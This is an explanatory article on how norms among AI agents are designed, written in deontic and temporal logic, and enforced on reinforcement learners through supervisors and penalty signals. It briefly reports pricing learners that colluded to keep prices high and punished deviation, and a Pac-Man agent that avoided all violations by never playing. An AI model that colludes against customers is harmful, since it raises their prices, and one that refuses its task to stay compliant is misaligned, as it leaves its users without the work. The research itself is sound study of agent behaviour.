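# Social norms among AI agents: logical constraints, soft loss terms, imposed rules and emergence through learning

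## What is a norm among artificial agents, and in what ways can one arise?

Social norms among AI agents are standards of behaviour shared by a group of artificial agents, such as driverless cars at a junction, trading programs in a market or coding assistants working on the same software. These agents get in one another's way, compete for resources, and can harm the rest of the group by pursuing their individual goals. People handle such problems partly through norms, most of them unwritten. Among artificial agents, a designer can build in a norm, or the agents can develop one as they learn from one another, and many systems combine the two.

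### Agents, rewards and a shared store

An agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on its own for some time in pursuit of goals. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact. These are roughly the definitions in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025). An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. An agent that learns by reinforcement receives a number, called its reward, after each step and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time.

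The usual mathematical model for a group of learning agents is the Markov game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard form, which it traces to a 1994 paper by Littman. The game has a set of states, a set of actions open to each agent in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of every possible next state once all the agents have acted. Each agent *i* has its own reward function rᵢ, and tries to maximise its expected return:

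Jᵢ = E[ rᵢ(step 0) + γ·rᵢ(step 1) + γ²·rᵢ(step 2) + … ]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Agent *i* controls only its own actions, but its reward rᵢ depends on every agent's actions, which is what matters for norms.

Take five agents that draw on one store. It could hold water, battery charge or computing time. In every round each agent draws the one unit it needs, and it can also take one extra unit. The extra unit is worth 3 to the agent that takes it and costs each of the other four 1, so the group loses 1 every time (3 − 4). An agent's payoff for the round then depends on its own choice and on how many of the others take extra:

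| Others that take an extra unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for holding back | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Payoff for taking | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An agent gets 3 more by taking than by holding back, whatever the others do. But if all five take, each ends the round on −1, whereas each would get 0 if all five held back. This is a social dilemma, because each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. An agent that holds back while the other four take gets −4, the worst payoff in the table.

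In the simplest version, the store refills after each round and the state never changes. If overdrawing shrinks the stock for later rounds, the stock becomes part of the state, and modeling it requires the full Markov game.

### Conventions and norms

A convention, such as keeping to the right on the road, is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and each agent prefers to follow it as long as the others do. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), his analysis requires that everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers general conformity provided that nearly all the others conform. There must also be an alternative, such as keeping to the left, that everyone would prefer if nearly all the others followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge. Such a convention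 is arbitrary, and it perpetuates itself because a driver who expects oncoming traffic to keep to the right will do the same without being forced to.

Restraint at the shared store is different, because an agent that fully expects the other four to hold back still gains 3 by taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) likewise distinguishes following a convention, which serves the individual's immediate interest, from conforming to a social norm, which almost never does.

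Something therefore has to change the payoffs. Suppose that an agent that takes an extra unit can expect the others to shut it out of the next round, which would lose it 4. Taking now nets 3 − 4 = −1, so holding back is the better choice. If nobody would react, taking is better again. The possibility of sanctions thus gives the store two stable states instead of one. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri made the general point that a norm turns a mixed-motive game into a coordination game. On her account, people conform when they believe that enough others conform, and that enough others expect them to conform and may punish them if they don't.

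A norm is a shared standard that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved, and breaking it has consequences. It differs from a physical limit because agents can break it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a red light, which, unlike a concrete barrier, does not physically stop a car. Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-agent Systems* (2007), which describes a research seminar, includes agents' freedom to decide whether to follow the norms in its definition of such a system.

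The border between convention and norm is not sharp. Lewis argued that conventions tend to turn into norms, because someone who flouts a convention acts against other people's preferences as well as his own, and those who see it reproach him. Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, because rational agents could in theory keep up a convention without ever regarding it as a standard or punishing a lapse. Gilbert's case is quite ordinary for software, though it may sound far-fetched for people, since a program can learn to keep to the right without any means of expressing disapproval.

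### The five parts of a norm

A norm can be divided into five parts. Its *content* is what it forbids or requires, here "take no extra unit". Its *detection* is how a breach is discovered and the culprit identified, such as by a meter on the tap or neighbours who watch. The *motive* is the agent's reason to comply, and the *sanction* is what happens to an agent that does not. *Revision* is how the content changes when circumstances change.

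The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast built a model of social order on a separation of this kind. According to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the model starts with only a classification of behaviour as punishable or not. Norms result if enough members of the group then punish the same things. The classification may come from a court or a legislature, or it may exist only in what people do and believe, in which case an outsider has to work it out by watching them.

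Most models of norms concentrate on compliance, but Hadfield and Weingast thought punishment was the harder problem. If an agent at the store loses something by shutting out an overdrawer, each of the four victims would rather leave the job to the other three. This is second-order free riding, and a designer who specifies a sanction therefore also needs to specify who will bear that loss.

Agents comply with norms for different reasons. *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) lists agents that always comply, those that comply when it benefits them, those that comply when it benefits the whole society, and those that comply as a favour to another agent they like. Some of the motive usually comes from outside the agent. Darius and colleagues noted in late 2025 that no software agent set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers.

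Morris-Martin and colleagues point out that if norms are fixed at design time, somebody has to redesign all the agents when the situation changes. For example, the norm "take no extra unit" may be too lax if a drought halves the store, and it is pointless after heavy rain.

A designer can supply any of these five parts and leave the rest to learning. Three systems show how differently the split can fall.

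*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that puts a newcomer into a simulated café or shop with other agents, under one of 50 deliberately arbitrary rules, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. The rule stays fixed throughout. The software detects each breach at once, marks the offender with a red cross that everyone can see, and deducts a penalty. The newcomer only has to learn what the rule is. Even so, after 200 steps of interaction, the best language model tested completed its task without a breach in only 55.3% of the test episodes.

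In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the agents know the norms from the start because the designer states them in their prompts, such as "do not post toxic content". Detecting violations depends on the agents, which compete with one another and can report a rival's actions. A report may lead to the rival's removal, after which the rival earns nothing.

Pricing programs are close to the other extreme. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which reinforcement learners repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The learners came to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish deviations with temporary price wars. No designer wrote the pricing rule or the punishment. The case also shows that a norm need not be good, since customers would pay higher prices under this one.

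### Three ways to design a norm

In the logical approach, a designer writes the norm as a formula. Deontic operators, which are symbols for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden", let the designer state, in a form that another program can check, that taking an extra unit is forbidden. The formula can then serve as a hard constraint, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's options or rules out policies that would break the norm. The approach is attractive because it is precise, but someone has to define "unit", "extra" and "round" exactly enough to cover every case.

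A soft term puts the norm into what the agent optimises. In NormGym, the reward is the task reward minus a penalty λ for each breach, and the designer sets λ. At the store, an agent that overdraws still gains 1 when λ = 2, so a learner will keep overdrawing. At λ = 4 it stops. The agent can still break the norm, and will whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares two learners in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One optimised the task reward alone, and the other had extra terms that rewarded predictable outcomes, alignment of values and awareness of which side had the advantage. Only the learner with the extra terms matched the performance of language-model agents that followed the same three principles. Task reward alone therefore did not produce the behaviour, but the learner did not discover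 the principles either, because the researchers had chosen them beforehand.

A designer or institution sets the content of an imposed norm and applies it to every agent in the system. The best-developed version is the electronic institution, which *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes as a machine-readable specification of roles and norms, together with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. The store's operator could fit a valve that stops agents from taking the extra unit (regimentation) or leave the tap open and fine offenders (enforcement). The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage common resources like this store over long periods, and in 2012 Pitt and colleagues showed that her design principles can be written as formal axioms and run in an agent system.

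These approaches concern different aspects of a norm, so it is misleading to present them as rivals, as is often done. Logic is a way to write the norm, a soft term is a place to put it inside the learner, and imposition is about who sets it. The operator of the store could use all three at once by writing the prohibition in logic, having a program convert every breach of the formula into a deduction from the agent's reward, and applying this to all five agents. The reinsurance model in *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025) similarly uses norms and regulations as hard constraints on what the agents may do, and also includes a reward component that penalises breaches of prudential and governance rules.

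### Top-down and bottom-up

Surveys of the field tend to divide norms into those that come top-down, from an authority, and those that come bottom-up, from the population. Morris-Martin and colleagues connect this division with two views of what a norm is. On the prescriptive view, a norm is an obligation, permission or prohibition that the agents or the system usually store explicitly. On the emergence view, it is the action that most agents prefer in a given situation, and usually nothing in the system represents it as a norm.

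*A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024) extends the contrast to several other features. Prescriptive norms, such as traffic laws, are set centrally, written down, mandatory, fairly inflexible and enforced by formal sanctions. Emergent norms, such as giving up a bus seat to an elderly person, arise from interaction, and agents learn them implicitly, adopt them voluntarily and reinforce them through informal approval.

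Among artificial agents, these features need not occur together, though the description fits human law and custom fairly well. The rules in NormGym have a central origin and an automatic penalty, but a newcomer has no written code and must learn them by watching. A norm in a prompt may rely entirely on reports from other agents. Even purely top-down design varies in its timing. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) distinguishes off-line design, which Shoham and Tennenholtz pioneered and which settles the norms before the agents start work, from synthesis while the system runs. It also mentions a hybrid in which designated agents propose norms and the rest select and spread the ones that perform best. Each of the five parts therefore needs to be classified separately as top-down or bottom-up.

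### When is a norm emergent?

Simulation researchers most often consider a norm to have emerged once a fixed share of the population behaves the same way. Morris-Martin and colleagues report that this threshold is usually 90% but has ranged from 35% to 100%. They question whether it is valid to say that a norm has emerged if agents merely learn the most rewarding action and have no concept of a norm.

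Counting how many people do something can suggest a norm where there is none, or miss one that exists. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on social norms cites a report that starving Ik hunters went out alone to avoid having to share their catch. Counting acts of sharing would have missed the sharing norm that led them to hunt alone.

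Three tests work better: nobody specified the norm's content, separate runs of the same system can settle on different content, and an agent that deviates does worse because of how the other agents behave. The last two come from Anagnou and Salge, who wanted a definition that makes no assumptions about what goes on inside an agent. They argue that definitions based on human psychology can be used to find norms only where machines happen to work as people do.

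Asking who specified a norm's content identifies norms that spread by learning but started with a designer. Morris-Martin and colleagues describe simulations with "norm entrepreneurs", agents that the experimenter inserts to suggest a particular rule. If these agents made up around 30% of the population, the norm they suggested took hold, even where a different norm had prevailed.

Comparing runs helps identify outcomes that the situation forces on everyone, which are not norms. Anagnou and Salge give the example of the race among high-frequency traders. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Speed is not a norm here because every market with the same design ends up in the same race, even though nobody ordered it and a slow firm loses because of what its rivals do. The environment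 may still narrow the options for a norm, as long as it leaves more than one. In a survey of more than 300 villages in India, almost everyone within a village used the same terms for crop-sharing contracts, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

To test whether deviating from a pattern lowers an agent's reward because of how other agents respond, the experimenter removes the agents' means of affecting one another's rewards and checks whether the pattern disappears. Tooth-brushing would persist because it benefits people regardless of how others respond. However, people also keep following some norms long after anyone has enforced them, and Anagnou and Salge still count a pattern as a norm if the same community once maintained it. A trained agent whose policy is frozen may likewise keep following a pattern when no one can punish deviation, so the agents have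 to keep learning during the experiment.

The tests do not separate norms from conventions. Driving on the right can pass all of them, because oncoming cars make deviation dangerous enough, and Anagnou and Salge accept such a pattern as a norm. Under the stricter definition, it is a norm only if agents also treat deviation as a breach and respond to it.

Suppose five learning agents share the store with no rule about extra units. If they all end up taking extra units, that is not a norm, because an agent that held back would lose 3 whatever the others did. In another run, they might learn to shut out anyone who takes an extra unit, so that nobody does. In a third, they might allow one extra unit per round, strictly in turn, and shut out anyone who takes out of turn. Over five rounds, the rotation leaves each agent with −1 (3 for its own turn, minus 4 for the others'), compared with 0 if nobody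 takes and −5 if everyone always takes. Full restraint and the rotation would both pass all three tests, although every agent does worse under the rotation.

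## How are norms written in logic?

A designer can write the rule for the shared store with deontic operators. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave the logic of these operators, deontic logic, its modern form in 1951. A close relative of his system became known as standard deontic logic, but it cannot properly handle instructions for what to do after someone has broken a rule. Almost every rule book contains such instructions, and software needs them too, so repairs to the logic matter more here than the original system.

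### Obligatory, permitted and forbidden

Von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1957), a reprint of the 1951 paper, starts from permission, which he leaves undefined. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its omission is forbidden. An act is indifferent if both it and its omission are permitted, like smoking in a smoking compartment.

Later logicians usually start from obligation instead. With O for "it is obligatory that" and ¬ for "not", the other two operators are:

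- permitted: P p = ¬O¬p (p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory)
- forbidden: F p = O¬p (p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory)

If x stands for "the agent takes an extra unit", the rule at the store is F x, which can also be written as O¬x or ¬P x.

Von Wright also held that for any act, either the act or its omission is permitted. Without this principle, both could be forbidden, and an agent would break a rule whatever it did.

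Logicians usually interpret these symbols using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), standard deontic logic divides the worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Something is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable world, permitted if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none. At the store, the acceptable worlds are those in which nobody overdraws. The actual world need not be acceptable, so "x is forbidden" and "x happens" can both be true. Von Wright's principle becomes the requirement that at least one world is always acceptable.

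One consequence is that whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory, which looks suspicious. If an agent ought to post a letter, then it ought to post the letter or burn it, since posting it makes "post or burn" true. An agent that burns the letter could then point to an obligation it has met. A programmer might dismiss this problem because nobody would write such a rule.

### What to do after a breach

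"If you return the book late, pay a fine" is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only once someone has violated another obligation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot represent such rules. His example has four statements, where g means that Jones goes to help his neighbours and t that he tells them he is coming:

1. Jones ought to go: O g
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(g → t)
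3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O¬t
4. He does not go: ¬g

These statements sound consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In the logic, however, Jones goes in every acceptable world (statement 1), and in every acceptable world where he goes, he tells them (statement 2). So he tells them in every acceptable world, which means O t. But statements 3 and 4 together give O¬t, so he does not tell them in any acceptable world. There is at least one acceptable world, and in it he both tells them and does not tell them, which is a contradiction.

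Statements 2 and 3 have different forms. Giving them the same form removes the contradiction, but it makes one of them trivially true. If statement 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it is true because Jones never stays at home in an acceptable world. For the same reason, anything is obligatory "if he stays at home", including burning down the neighbours' house. If statement 2 becomes g → O t instead, it is true merely because Jones does not go.

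Letting obligations conflict does not help either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* notes that in any logic in this family, a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. In one version it discusses, you ought to keep a promise and ought to apologise if you break it, and the logic also yields an obligation to both keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

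The problem arises because standard deontic logic divides worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Once Jones has stayed at home, he is outside the acceptable worlds, and the logic does not distinguish a bad outcome from a worse one. In 1969, Bengt Hansson proposed ranking the worlds instead. A conditional obligation O(q | p), read "if p, then q is obligatory", is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. The best worlds for Jones are those where he goes and tells his neighbours. Among the worlds where he stays at home, the best are those where he did not tell them to expect him. Under this ranking, all four of Chisholm's statements are true together.

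The drawback is that "Jones ought not to tell them" no longer follows from "if Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them" and "Jones does not go". If a logic allows that step without limits and also lets obligations follow from other obligations, the contradiction returns. James Forrester's gentle murder case shows how. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023) derives that if Smith does murder Jones, he ought to murder him gently. Because a gentle murder is still a murder, it follows that Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts his obligation not to.

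According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common compromise is to draw the conclusion only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. This suits software fairly well, because a log of past actions is settled. Philosophers are less satisfied, and Thomason argues that Chisholm's paradox has no single solution because it contains several separate problems, such as how to formalise conditional obligations and how the meaning of "ought" shifts with context.

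### Weak constraints and defeasible rules

A more practical option for programmers is to let a program violate a norm and incur a penalty. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) does this with answer set programming, where the programmer describes what a solution must look like and a solver searches for sets of statements that fit. An ordinary constraint eliminates any set that violates it, while a weak constraint only adds a penalty. Each weak constraint also has a priority level, and the solver returns the sets with the lowest total penalties, comparing higher levels first.

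Suppose that the store has a further rule: an agent that takes an extra unit must put one back. Following the templates of Hatschka and colleagues, a designer would write three kinds of weak constraint:

- a level-2 penalty if the solution does not include "taking is forbidden"
- a level-2 penalty if the agent has taken a unit and the solution does not include "returning one is obligatory"
- a level-1 penalty for each obligation or prohibition in the solution, so that the solver does not add needless ones.

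If the agent takes nothing, the solution with the lowest penalty contains the prohibition and no duty to return anything. If the agent has taken a unit, the solution must omit the prohibition, because the encoding never lets a solution contain both a prohibition and the forbidden act. The solution then incurs the penalty and includes a duty to return a unit. This is consistent, but it is a little odd that after the breach the norms in force no longer include the one the agent broke, and only the penalty shows that the breach occurred.

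Levels also resolve conflicts that standard deontic logic cannot express. In a dilemma that goes back to Plato, someone has promised to meet a friend but must take a child to hospital. The hospital rule gets level 3 and the promise level 2, so the solver keeps the hospital rule.

Contrary-to-duty rules are easy to confuse with exceptions. Hatschka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a holiday cottage that must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea is an exception and may have a fence of any colour. A white fence inland is still a breach, though a lesser one than a fence of another colour. Encoding the colour rule as an exception would wrongly permit white fences everywhere. In the templates, an exception removes a penalty, whereas a contrary-to-duty rule adds a new one once the breach has happened.

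Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions more directly. Its rules hold in typical cases, but a "defeater" can block their conclusions. For example, birds usually fly, but learning that a bird is a penguin blocks the conclusion that it flies. An extra premise can never remove a conclusion this way in classical logic, which is why *Defeasibility applied to Forrester's paradox*, by Chingoma and Meyer, tries defeasible reasoning on the gentle murder case. At the store, "taking an extra unit is forbidden" could be a defeasible rule, with a fire as its defeater.

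### Triggers, deadlines and penalties

None of these formulas specifies when an agent has to act. A simple first step is to treat a norm as a pair of a condition and what becomes obligatory when it holds. Input/output logic does this, taking facts as input and producing obligations as output. It also avoids an old philosophical worry that commands cannot have a logic because they are neither true nor false.

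Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, use five items:

⟨operator, trigger, target action, deadline, penalty⟩

Their example is an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. One of its norms is ⟨forbidden, detect shock, build shelter, 3, 5⟩. This means that the agent must not start building a shelter for three time units after it finishes detecting a shock, and a breach carries a penalty of 5. If detection starts at time 3 and takes one unit, the ban runs from time 4 up to, but not including, time 7. An obligation has the same form, but the agent breaks it by failing to act within the period.

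A small change in these definitions can make a norm impossible to break. Shams and colleagues also allow a version in which a prohibited action counts only if the agent starts and finishes it before the deadline. Building a shelter takes four time units, so under that version no agent could break the three-unit ban.

For the store, let each round last ten ticks of a clock and let drawing a unit take one tick. The rule can then be:

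⟨forbidden, draw, draw, 9, 4⟩

The trigger and the target are the same action, because taking an extra unit means drawing a second time. An agent that draws at tick 0 finishes at tick 1 and must not draw again before tick 10, when the next round begins. The penalty of 4 exceeds the gain of 3.

This contains a subtle mistake. The designer wanted one draw per round but wrote a minimum gap between draws. If an agent waits until tick 5 for its first draw, it finishes at tick 6, and the ban then lasts until tick 15. Its ordinary draw at tick 10 therefore counts as a violation.

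Temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "next" and "until", can express the intended rule:

AG( draw → AX A[ ¬draw U new ] )

Here A means "on every possible future", G "at every tick", X "at the next tick" and U "until". The symbol "draw" is true whenever the agent draws, and "new" is true at the first tick of each round. The formula means that whenever the agent draws, it does not draw again until a new round has begun. The agent that drew at tick 5 can now draw at tick 10.

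A norm written as a formula, unlike one written as a tuple, cannot specify what happens after a breach. A run of the system either satisfies the formula or fails it. To describe what follows a failure, the logic needs a symbol for violation. Alan Ross Anderson introduced one in the 1950s by defining "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if not p, then there is a violation". In temporal logic, however, a single violation symbol is too crude. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, note that earlier systems marked each moment as either in violation or not, so they could not represent repeated violations. One definition ruled out any violation once the agent had done what was required, which makes no sense for rent that is due every month.

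Mellema and Dignum therefore label each violation with the norm, the agent and the time, which lets the violation of one norm activate another. For example, someone who drops litter in a plaza violates the first norm, and this activates a second that requires them to pick up the litter within a few time steps or pay a fine. The same approach would work for an agent that has to return an extra unit by the end of the next round.

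Taking timing into account also removes some of the contrary-to-duty contradictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the duty to keep a promise and the duty to apologise are ordinary obligations in force at different times. This is not a general solution, because it doesn't resolve the fence example, where the inland owner of a white fence breaks the rule against fences while obeying the rule that any fence must be white.

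### What a designer can check

Once a norm is in this form, a program can find violations in a log of actions and their times. With the tuples, this takes little more than comparing numbers.

A program can also check for conflicts between norms before any agent runs. Shams and colleagues count an obligation and a prohibition as conflicting if they concern the same action and their periods overlap. Two obligations conflict if they require incompatible actions in overlapping periods. For example, evacuating an area and building a shelter there are incompatible because building can start only after the evacuation. Suppose that the store's operator adds ⟨obligatory, hear alarm, draw, 3, 10⟩ so that agents fetch water for a fire. An agent that has already drawn in that round and then hears the alarm is both obliged to draw and prohibited from drawing. The program can report this conflict, but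 the designer has to decide which norm should take priority. The planning method of Shams and colleagues uses penalties for this. It values a plan at the worth of the goals it achieves minus the penalties for the norms it breaks, so the agent draws, because breaking the prohibition loses it 4 and breaking the obligation would lose it 10.

The most ambitious use of logic is to prove that every permitted run has some property. *Conservative Social Laws*, by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, represents a system as a set of states with transitions between them. A social law is a set of forbidden transitions, which must leave at least one legal transition out of every reachable state. The designer writes the objective as a temporal-logic formula, and a program tests the law by deleting the forbidden transitions and checking whether the formula is true of the remaining system.

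In a stricter example, the store refills to exactly five units at the start of each round, and the objective is AG ¬dry, meaning that no agent ever finds the store empty when it comes for its unit. Without a law this fails, because one agent can draw twice and leave nothing for the last. If the law deletes any agent's second draw in a round, the five agents draw at most five units, and the objective holds in every remaining run. The check covers all of these runs, whereas testing the agents could only sample them. The time the check takes grows moderately with the number of states, but each extra agent multiplies that number. Finding a law that works is much harder than checking one.

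Several laws may achieve the same objective, and Ågotnes and colleagues argue that a society will more readily accept the one that changes the system least. The number of deleted transitions is not always a good measure of that change. In their example, an administrator can lend a laptop to any of three interchangeable teachers. Deleting the handover to one teacher counts as a change, but every formula in the logic keeps the same truth value.

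The formulas so far concern what happens on all paths or on some path, and neither is quite what an agent at the store cares about. "On every path, agent 1 gets its unit" is false if agent 1 might not bother to draw. "On some path, agent 1 gets its unit" is true even if that depends on the goodwill of the other four. Van der Hoek, Mark Roberts and Wooldridge extended social laws to alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what an agent or a coalition is able to bring about whatever the others do. A designer could then set the objective

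⟨⟨1⟩⟩( ¬new U served )

for the rest of each round, meaning that agent 1 has a strategy that gets it a unit before the next round begins. Without the law this is false, because the other four can empty the store first. With the law they take at most four units, so one is left.

### Who supplies the predicates and the exceptions?

All these proofs depend on symbols that somebody has to connect to the world. This is easy for "draw" if there is a meter on the tap, but not for "toxic content", which appears in one of the norms in the previous section. Logic cannot define that term.

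The problem appears even in a very small world. Hatschka and colleagues tested their method on a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts. Their program has no symbol for eating a ghost, so it forbids moves towards a vulnerable ghost nearby, and they had to work out which relative positions the rule should cover. Pac-Man could still eat a ghost, for instance when the two approached a power pellet from perpendicular directions and he ate the pellet, which made the ghost vulnerable, and then the ghost. Hatschka and colleagues concluded that even simple obligations can need many weak constraints. Obligations to maintain a condition are harder to encode. An agent told to see to it that a child stays dry must avoid splashing the child and may also have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming.

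A similar objection is that nobody can list every exception in advance. Defeasible logic does not require a full list, because the designer can write the general rule now and add the fire exception later without rewriting anything else. This makes a rule book much easier to maintain, but it does not help an agent that meets a fire before anyone has added the exception. The designer also still has to rank the rules and decide whether each new clause is an exception or a contrary-to-duty rule. The wrong choice changes what is allowed, as the white fence example showed. In Hatschka and colleagues' method, a person has to make this classification as the first step.

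The reply doesn't address how an agent determines which predicates are true. A defeasible rule can withdraw "drawing is forbidden" once "there is a fire" is among the facts, but a sensor or classifier has to add that fact. If the smoke detector fails, an agent can let the building burn while following a provably consistent set of norms.

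## How is a learning agent made to obey a logical norm?

A learning agent chooses actions by their expected reward, not by checking them against rules. In Q-learning, which most of the experiments below use, the agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*. This value estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes *a* and then acts as well as it can. To make such an agent obey a formula, a designer can block forbidden actions as the agent tries to take them, train the agent to predict violations as well as reward, or search for a good policy only among those that satisfy the formula.

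### Filtering the agent's actions

A shield is a program that stands between a learner and its environment and blocks actions that would break a specification. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues explain in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022) that the usual shield comes from a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe a single run of a system. A program computes the shield before the agent starts work.

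A "normative supervisor" checks the agent's actions at runtime, using a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. An operator can therefore change the rules without retraining the agent. The logic also handles contrary-to-duty rules, which LTL does not handle properly.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, first applied the supervisor to the version of Pac-Man that forbids eating ghosts. In the ordinary game, the ghosts kill Pac-Man on contact, but after he eats a power pellet they become "scared" for a while and he can eat them for 200 points each. One decision goes like this:

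1. *Observation.* Pac-Man is at (2, 3) on the grid, and a scared ghost is two squares north of him at (2, 5). He can go north, south, east or west, or stop.
2. *Translation.* The supervisor turns this into facts: where Pac-Man is, where the ghost is, and that the ghost is scared. It also generates rules for this position. One of them makes any ghost within one step of (2, 4) count as in range to the north.
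3. *Inference.* Going north towards a scared ghost in range counts as eating it, and eating ghosts is forbidden. The theorem prover concludes that going north is forbidden and finds nothing against the other four actions.
4. *Choice.* The supervisor passes those four to the trained policy, which takes the one with the highest Q-value.
5. *Fallback.* If no action complies, the supervisor tests each one by telling the prover that it is obligatory. The action's score is the number of norms that then apply minus the number that are defeated, and the supervisor picks the action with the best score.

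The rule in step 2 is deliberately cautious, since the ghost might have moved away. The fallback matters when two scared ghosts trap Pac-Man in a corridor. Its score counts broken norms but ignores how serious they are, so, all else being equal, breaking one grave norm scores better than breaking two trivial ones.

The filter works well in a full-sized maze with two ghosts. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) reports that, over 1,000 games, a learner without the filter ate about 1.67 ghosts per game and one with it ate 0.04. The win rate hardly changed (90.8% without the filter and 91.1% with it). The average score fell by 330 points, from 1,546 to 1,216, but about 325 of those points were lost by obeying the norm itself, since the filtered learner ate 1.63 fewer ghosts per game at 200 points each.

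Hatschka and colleagues replaced the theorem prover with an answer-set program. Compared with the original supervisor's published results, ghosts eaten per game fell from 0.043 to 0.031, and average running time fell from 10.1 seconds to 6.7. In a "vegetarian" version, which protects only the blue ghost, their program cut blue ghosts eaten per game from 0.01 to 0.001, but the win rate fell from 94.0% to 90.6%. They think this is probably because Pac-Man now avoids eating the ghost even when that means losing the game.

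### Training on violations

A filter can also ruin an agent's performance by blocking the plan it has learned. Neufeld compares this to a car that is stopped only at the boundary of private land and has to turn back. A car that had learned about the ban would have taken another road from the start.

Neufeld therefore uses the theorem prover during training. Besides the reward for the task, the agent receives a second signal:

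R(s, a) = −1 if the prover shows that *a* is forbidden in *s*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent learns separate Q-values for the two signals. It can then combine them by adding them with a weight, or by putting compliance strictly first. A taxi example from Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, shows how strict priority works. A customer is waiting on a city street, there is a parking spot nearby, and the speed limit is 50 km/h. The learned values are:

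| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, which are driving at 30 or 50 km/h. It then chooses the one with the higher reward and drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are the most compliant. Doubling the penalty doubles every value in the second set, so their ranking stays the same. But if the agent adds the two values, someone must still choose the weight.

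With the prover, the designer can also write norms in more abstract terms. In Neufeld's rule book, Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. The prover derives the ban on eating the ghost from these rules, so the designer doesn't have to write it separately.

Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games in a tiny maze, five squares by three with a single ghost, and tested them over 1,000. Both ways of combining the values gave the same results:

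| | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| With the supervisor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| With training on violations only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| With both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped every violation but made the agent play far worse. Training on violations preserved the agent's play and removed all but a sixth of the violations. Combining the two produced the best play and almost no violations. The proofs apply only to the policy that is best according to the true values. Training had evidently not found that policy, since the supervisor could remove almost all of the remaining violations (0.142).

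In the larger maze, giving compliance strict priority failed. Pac-Man stayed at his starting position, where he could not break the norm, and never played the game.

This method is also weak on contrary-to-duty rules. Suppose an agent ought to keep a promise and, if it does not, ought to apologise. It can do only one thing at a time, so the duty to keep the promise forbids every other action. Apologising and doing nothing both earn −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the apology. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) changes the technique to deal with such cases. Its agents minimise penalties for violations, and in case studies the revised method captured contrary-to-duty rules, exceptions and deadlines.

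### Exceptions that an agent can exploit

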